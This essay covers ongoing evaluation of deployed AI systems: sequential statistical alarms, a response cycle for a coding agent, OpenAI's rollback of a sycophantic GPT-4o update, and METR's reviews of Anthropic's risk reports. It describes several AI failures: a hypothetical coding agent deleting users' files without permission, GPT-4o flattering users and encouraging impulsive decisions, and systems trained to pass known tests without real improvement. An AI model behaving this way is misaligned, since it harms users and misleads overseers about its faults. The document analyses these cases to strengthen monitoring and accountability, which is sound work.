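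In *Developmental Evaluation* (2011), the American evaluator Michael Quinn Patton goes further and puts the evaluator on the team designing the programme. A charity might try several ways to help homeless teenagers and change them every month. An evaluator who waited for a finished programme would have nothing stable to judge, so Patton's evaluator brings evidence to the team's regular meetings and the team adjusts its plans. The team can get findings within days, and the people who hear them are the ones who must act on them. The evidence for this approach is again mostly case studies, including 12 that Patton and two colleagues collected in 2016. Participants often write these studies, and an evaluator who helped design a programme has a stake in its success.

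Developmental evaluation suits a coding agent whose developer changes it every week. But an evaluator in this role would not be independent.

Vaccine surveillance has the best evidence of the three. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) works with healthcare organisations that hold the medical records of millions of people. When a new vaccine comes into use, analysts check these records, often weekly, for possible harms listed in advance. An expert committee advises the CDC on whether to change its recommendations, and the drug regulator can change the vaccine's label or restrict its use.

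In early 2008, these continuous checks suggested that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused more fever-related seizures in small children than two separate injections did. In response, the committee withdrew its preference for the combined vaccine that February. A later study led by Nicola Klein estimated one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses.

The system also raises false alarms. In January 2023 it flagged a possible link between Pfizer's updated Covid booster and strokes in people aged 65 and over. The CDC and the regulator told the public but left their advice unchanged, because other large databases did not show the risk. An alarm is a reason to investigate, and treating every alarm as proof of harm would have deprived older people of a useful vaccine.

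Vaccine analysts get their records from healthcare organisations instead of the manufacturer, and a public authority can act on what they find. AI evaluators usually have neither a source of records independent of the developer nor an authority that can act on their findings.

### The statistics of looking every week

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose an evaluator tests every week whether the coding agent's failure rate has risen, using all the data collected so far, and raises an alarm if the result is significant at the 5% level. If the rate hasn't changed, one test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and ten tests have about a 19% chance of at least one. The chance would be 40% for ten independent tests, and is lower here only because each test reuses the earlier data. An evaluator who keeps testing will eventually raise a false alarm even if the agent never changes.

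The statistician Abraham Wald developed a remedy during the Second World War, the *sequential likelihood-ratio test*. The evaluator chooses a baseline failure rate, say 1%, and a worse rate worth detecting, say 2%. After each session, the evaluator calculates how much better the results so far fit the 2% rate than the 1% rate:

ratio = (0.02 ÷ 0.01)^failures × (0.98 ÷ 0.99)^successes

The ratio starts at 1. Each failure doubles it, and each success reduces it by about 1%. The evaluator raises an alarm if it reaches 20. Ten failures in 500 sessions would bring the ratio to about 7, and 12 would bring it to about 29.

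If the true failure rate is still 1%, the ratio's expected value stays at 1 however long the test runs. The ratio can never be negative, so if it reached 20 in more than 5% of tests, its average would exceed 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the evaluator checks the ratio after every session.

To work out how quickly the test detects a real rise to 2%, divide the logarithm of 20 by the average growth of the ratio's logarithm in each session:

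ln 20 ÷ (0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99)) = 2.996 ÷ 0.00391 ≈ 765 sessions

The true average number of sessions before the alarm is slightly higher, about 830, because the last failure usually pushes the ratio past 20. At 20,000 clean-up sessions a day, software that grades all of them would reach 765 in under an hour, while people reading 100 a day would need about eight days. The alarm would come after fewer than 200 sessions on average if the rate jumped to 4%, but after more than 7,500 if it rose only to 1.5%.

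Wald's test works less well for indefinite monitoring, because the ratio shrinks towards zero while an agent performs well. After 10,000 sessions at the 1% rate, a rise to 2% would typically take another 8,700 sessions to detect. Evaluators can avoid this by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method called CUSUM. This removes the 5% guarantee, so they have to decide how often they can tolerate a false alarm. With the alarm threshold at 20, an unchanged agent would trigger a false alarm about every 6,700 sessions, and a doubled failure rate would take about 580 sessions to detect. Raising the threshold to 200 would reduce false alarms to about one every 79,000 sessions but double the time to detection.

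All these figures assume that the baseline is right. If the evaluator estimated 1% from ten failures in 1,000 sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At 1.8%, the test would soon raise an alarm about an agent that had not got worse. A new grader can also cause a false alarm.

### A full cycle for a coding agent

An alarm is useful only if somebody has to respond to it. The table shows a proposed complete cycle for the coding agent. The deadlines are illustrative, and a more dangerous fault would need shorter ones.

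| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Question** | Does the agent delete files without permission in more than 1% of clean-up sessions? |
| **Trigger** | The ratio reaches its threshold, a customer permanently loses a file, or the developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools |
| **Evidence** | The evaluator gets the flagged sessions, a random sample of the others, the total number of sessions and the exact version |
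| **Rapid finding** | Within three working days, the evaluator writes two pages on what happened, how often, how certain this is and what remains unknown |
| **Named decision-maker** | The head of the product, or a named deputy, accepts or rejects the finding in writing within two days |
| **Change** | The developer requires approval for every deletion while it works on a lasting repair |
| **Retest** | The evaluator tries the repaired agent on project folders the developer has never seen, then samples real sessions |
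| **Public record** | Within 30 days, the evaluator publishes the finding, the decision, the reasons for it and the result of the retest |

The rapid finding has to be short because its first purpose is to support a temporary measure. An evaluator who is 80% sure that the agent is deleting customers' files should say so on the third day, since requiring approval for a few weeks does little harm if the finding is wrong. Retraining the model is more expensive and can wait for better evidence.

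One person should make the decision, because members of a committee may each assume that someone else will act. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators' public reports to list recommendations that the developer has not yet addressed, so that readers can see when it refuses to act.

People's time may limit the cycle more than computing power does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of the highest-priority cases, roughly one in 2,000, to people. That may be enough if the automated review ranks the cases well, but an evaluator would want to read some of those it rejected.

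### Time to fix, recurrence and other measures

A developer that runs this cycle repeatedly can measure how well it works by tracking three intervals. Time to detect runs from when the fault began until someone finds it. Time to decide runs from when the decision-maker receives the finding until they make a decision. Time to fix runs from that finding until a retest confirms the repair, because ending the count when the developer announces a repair would reward hasty repairs.

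Time to detect may be the longest of the three. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Even a repair within an hour of discovery would have left a gap of about 11 months.

The median time to fix can be misleading if it leaves out faults that are still open. Suppose evaluators report ten faults. The developer fixes six, after 5, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 15 days, and the other four are still open after 60 days. The median is nine days for the repaired faults but 13.5 days for all ten. A developer could keep the median for repaired faults low by never fixing the difficult ones. It should publish the median for all reported faults, along with the age of the oldest open fault.

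Delay also matters more when more people use the system. If the coding agent's failure rate has risen from 1% to 2% and customers run 20,000 clean-up sessions a day, each day of delay causes about 200 extra failures.

*Recurrence* is the share of repaired faults that return within a set period, such as six months, or in the next version of the model. Measuring it requires a fixed definition of "the same fault". If the agent stops deleting old invoices but starts deleting old contracts, the developer may count this as a new fault, even though a customer would consider it the same one. The evaluator should therefore define the fault by its cause or its harm before the repair begins.

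Changes in reporting can look like changes in the system. Lin and colleagues note that California has revised what companies must report about self-driving cars, so comparisons between data from before and after the revision need adjustment. US crash data can also contain several reports of one crash. Similarly, a new complaints button could make the coding agent's faults seem to recur more often, and duplicate complaints could cause one recurrence to be counted as five.

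### OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI went through most of this cycle in less than a week. It had updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI described how it released and withdrew the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and its own checks had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a temporary measure to reduce the problem. On Monday it began a fuller repair by returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could move this fast because it ran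 the model on its own servers and still had the old version.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it went ahead. OpenAI therefore took much longer than five days to act on the testers' warning.

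The training had also made users' approval a poor guide to the model's faults. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so this bias probably affected both the training and the trial meant to reveal its faults.

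OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad "personality" as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates.

There is some evidence that OpenAI followed through. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, reported that the score on a sycophancy test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In a preliminary measurement on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. That version of GPT-4o came after the rollback, so the rollback had evidently not ended the problem. OpenAI designed and ran both measurements. A retest by an outside evaluator with a private set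 of conversations could have been more convincing.

Many users missed GPT-4o after OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, and their protests led the company to restore it for paying customers within days. A developer that reviews a system while it is in use has to decide in advance which complaints would make it reverse a decision, because users may object to a fix as strongly as to a fault.

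### METR's reviews of two Anthropic risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a slower example, and outsiders played a much larger part in it. In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR objected mainly to how Anthropic had used a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%.

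Five employees initially chose another answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting this as a "no".

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Evidence from after the release supported a conclusion that the developer's report had not established.

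By August, Anthropic was considering more than full automation. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's threshold as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* adds that the August report scored models on how well they could substitute for the company's researchers. The table compares METR's main criticisms with what happened afterwards.

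| METR's criticism in the spring | What happened next | Was it a response to METR? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no" | METR expected a correction and dropped the point from its updated review | Yes, if Anthropic published the correction METR expected |
| The survey was small, coarse and worded in a leading way | The August report also used scores on a test of substituting for researchers (thezvi) | Unclear; a second source of evidence does not repair the survey |
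| Ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration | Anthropic assessed whether AI had doubled the pace of research (80,000 Hours) | Possibly; the change matches the criticism |
| Anthropic should report earlier signs of acceleration | In September it began publishing the share of its AI research that Claude leads (Mint) | Possibly; Anthropic said it wanted to inform the public |
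| Anthropic could veto the review | In November it could only redact (METR) | METR had said it wanted this change |

METR's best-documented success was therefore a correction to one sentence about a survey. Anthropic also made larger changes that fit METR's advice, but it may have had other reasons for them. METR's influence would be easier to judge if Anthropic had replied publicly to each recommendation and said which ones it accepted.

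The reviews were also slow. METR began the first on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and delivered the finished version on 27 April. It covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic's staff had been widely using the much more capable Mythos Preview since 24 February. METR's review of the August report's section on automated research appeared on 5 November, 113 days after that report's assessment date. Both reviews came too late to affect Anthropic's first months of using the models concerned.

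Reviewing only documents can be faster. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that models act against their developer's intentions, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. They called the work relatively lightweight, but they could not check much of what Anthropic had written without other evidence.

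### Acting on a finding by changing the threshold

In November, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold by July. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Cotra went further and wrote that, from her reading of the evidence, the threshold "has already been crossed". The disagreement matters in practice because, according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans that by the time it reaches the threshold, it will have made its AI harder to steal and will be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

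Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement the same day, which ETV Bharat reproduced. He also promised a report within weeks on how well the company was following its own policy, along with new safety and security measures. In the proposed cycle, this was a prompt acknowledgement, but the company had yet to make a decision.

Anthropic has responded to some evidence without waiting for a reviewer. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August report raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also said it had no plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. But it was not slowing development broadly, and its staff could still use the unreleased model.

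A developer can also respond to a worrying result by changing the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web points out that Anthropic thinks its models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new threshold.

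The new wording may be better, since the old phrase "significantly help" could describe a good textbook. But readers cannot easily tell whether a developer improved a threshold or moved it because its models were about to cross it. thezvi accepts that developers may sometimes loosen their rules on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is pending. A developer could partly answer this objection by applying both the old and new thresholds in its first report after a change. An outside review of the change would also help. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request external reviews of the risk reports but did not request one for the August report.

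### Candour against accountability

Air-accident investigators keep learning separate from blame so that witnesses will speak openly. Aid agencies struggled to combine learning with accountability in a single exercise. In the early 2010s, the committee that coordinates large international relief operations replaced its joint real-time evaluations with two exercises. In the first months of a major emergency, experienced managers from several agencies carry out an internal review to help the local team adjust its response. A formal evaluation for donors and the public follows.

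An AI developer could copy this division, but the public review might never happen. Once satisfied by the internal review, the developer would have little reason to pay for or cooperate with the public one. Agreeing on a fixed publication date before the review starts would protect the public's interest while still giving engineers some time to talk freely and repair the fault.

METR's first review of Anthropic suggests another solution. METR published two versions, one that assessed the February report as METR received it and one that took account of the corrections METR expected. It recommended that readers use the original version. With both versions public, Anthropic could get credit for correcting its account of the survey, and the public could still see its earlier error.

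### Adviser and judge

An evaluator who suggests a repair may find it hard to conclude later that the repair failed. Suppose the coding agent's evaluator recommends a new instruction against deleting files, but the deletions continue. The evaluator then has to report that its own advice failed, and may be tempted to blame unusual customers instead. Patton's developmental evaluators face this problem constantly because they help make the decisions whose results they study.

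METR has both advised Anthropic and evaluated it. In the spring it advised the company to track signs such as the efficiency of its training methods. By autumn it was using confidential data on that efficiency to judge how fast the company was progressing. The advice was sensible, and METR criticised Anthropic in both roles, so nothing suggests that it softened its findings to defend its earlier advice. Outside critics have instead pointed to METR's reliance on Anthropic's cooperation, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

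The simplest precaution is for evaluators to state what a repaired system must achieve and leave the method to the developer. "No more than one unauthorised deletion in 1,000 sessions" is a standard the evaluator can apply without having designed the repair. A second evaluator could also do the retest, but the field is small, so developers may have to reserve this for the most serious faults.

### Training to pass the evaluator's tests

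Once a developer knows what an evaluator measures, it may raise its system's score without improving the system. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target. It can happen without anyone cheating, because engineers who see a list of failed tests will work on those first and may keep whichever version of the model passes the most tests.

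thezvi raises this worry about Anthropic's own tests of whether its models are misaligned, on the grounds that a company which knows what it will measure is likely to manage it. Anthropic had Claude review the August report as well, and thezvi notes that Claude's review raised the same concern. A model's criticism of its own developer is weak evidence because the developer trained the model, though in this case the criticism ran against the developer's interest.

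Withholding some test cases from the developer is the main protection against mistaking a narrow repair for a general one. The evaluator of the coding agent could randomly split the project folders used in its tests into two sets and share only one with the developer, so that engineers can reproduce the fault. Suppose the agent fails on 30% of the folders in each set before the repair. If it later fails on 2% of the shared folders and 18% of the private ones, most of the improvement applies only to folders the developer has seen. Without the private set, the evaluator would have reported that the repair had almost eliminated the problem.

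A private test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the evaluator says which private folders caused a failure, the developer can fix the agent for those folders and ask for another retest. Even a pass or fail result reveals a little information, because a developer that submits 20 versions can keep the one that happened to pass. The evaluator should limit the number of retests, reveal only the total score and a few examples, and replace any folder it reveals.

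Real sessions still need to be checked after the repair, even if the test used unseen folders. If unauthorised deletions fall from 2% to 0.2% in the test but only to 1.5% in customers' sessions, the public record should still list the fault as unresolved.
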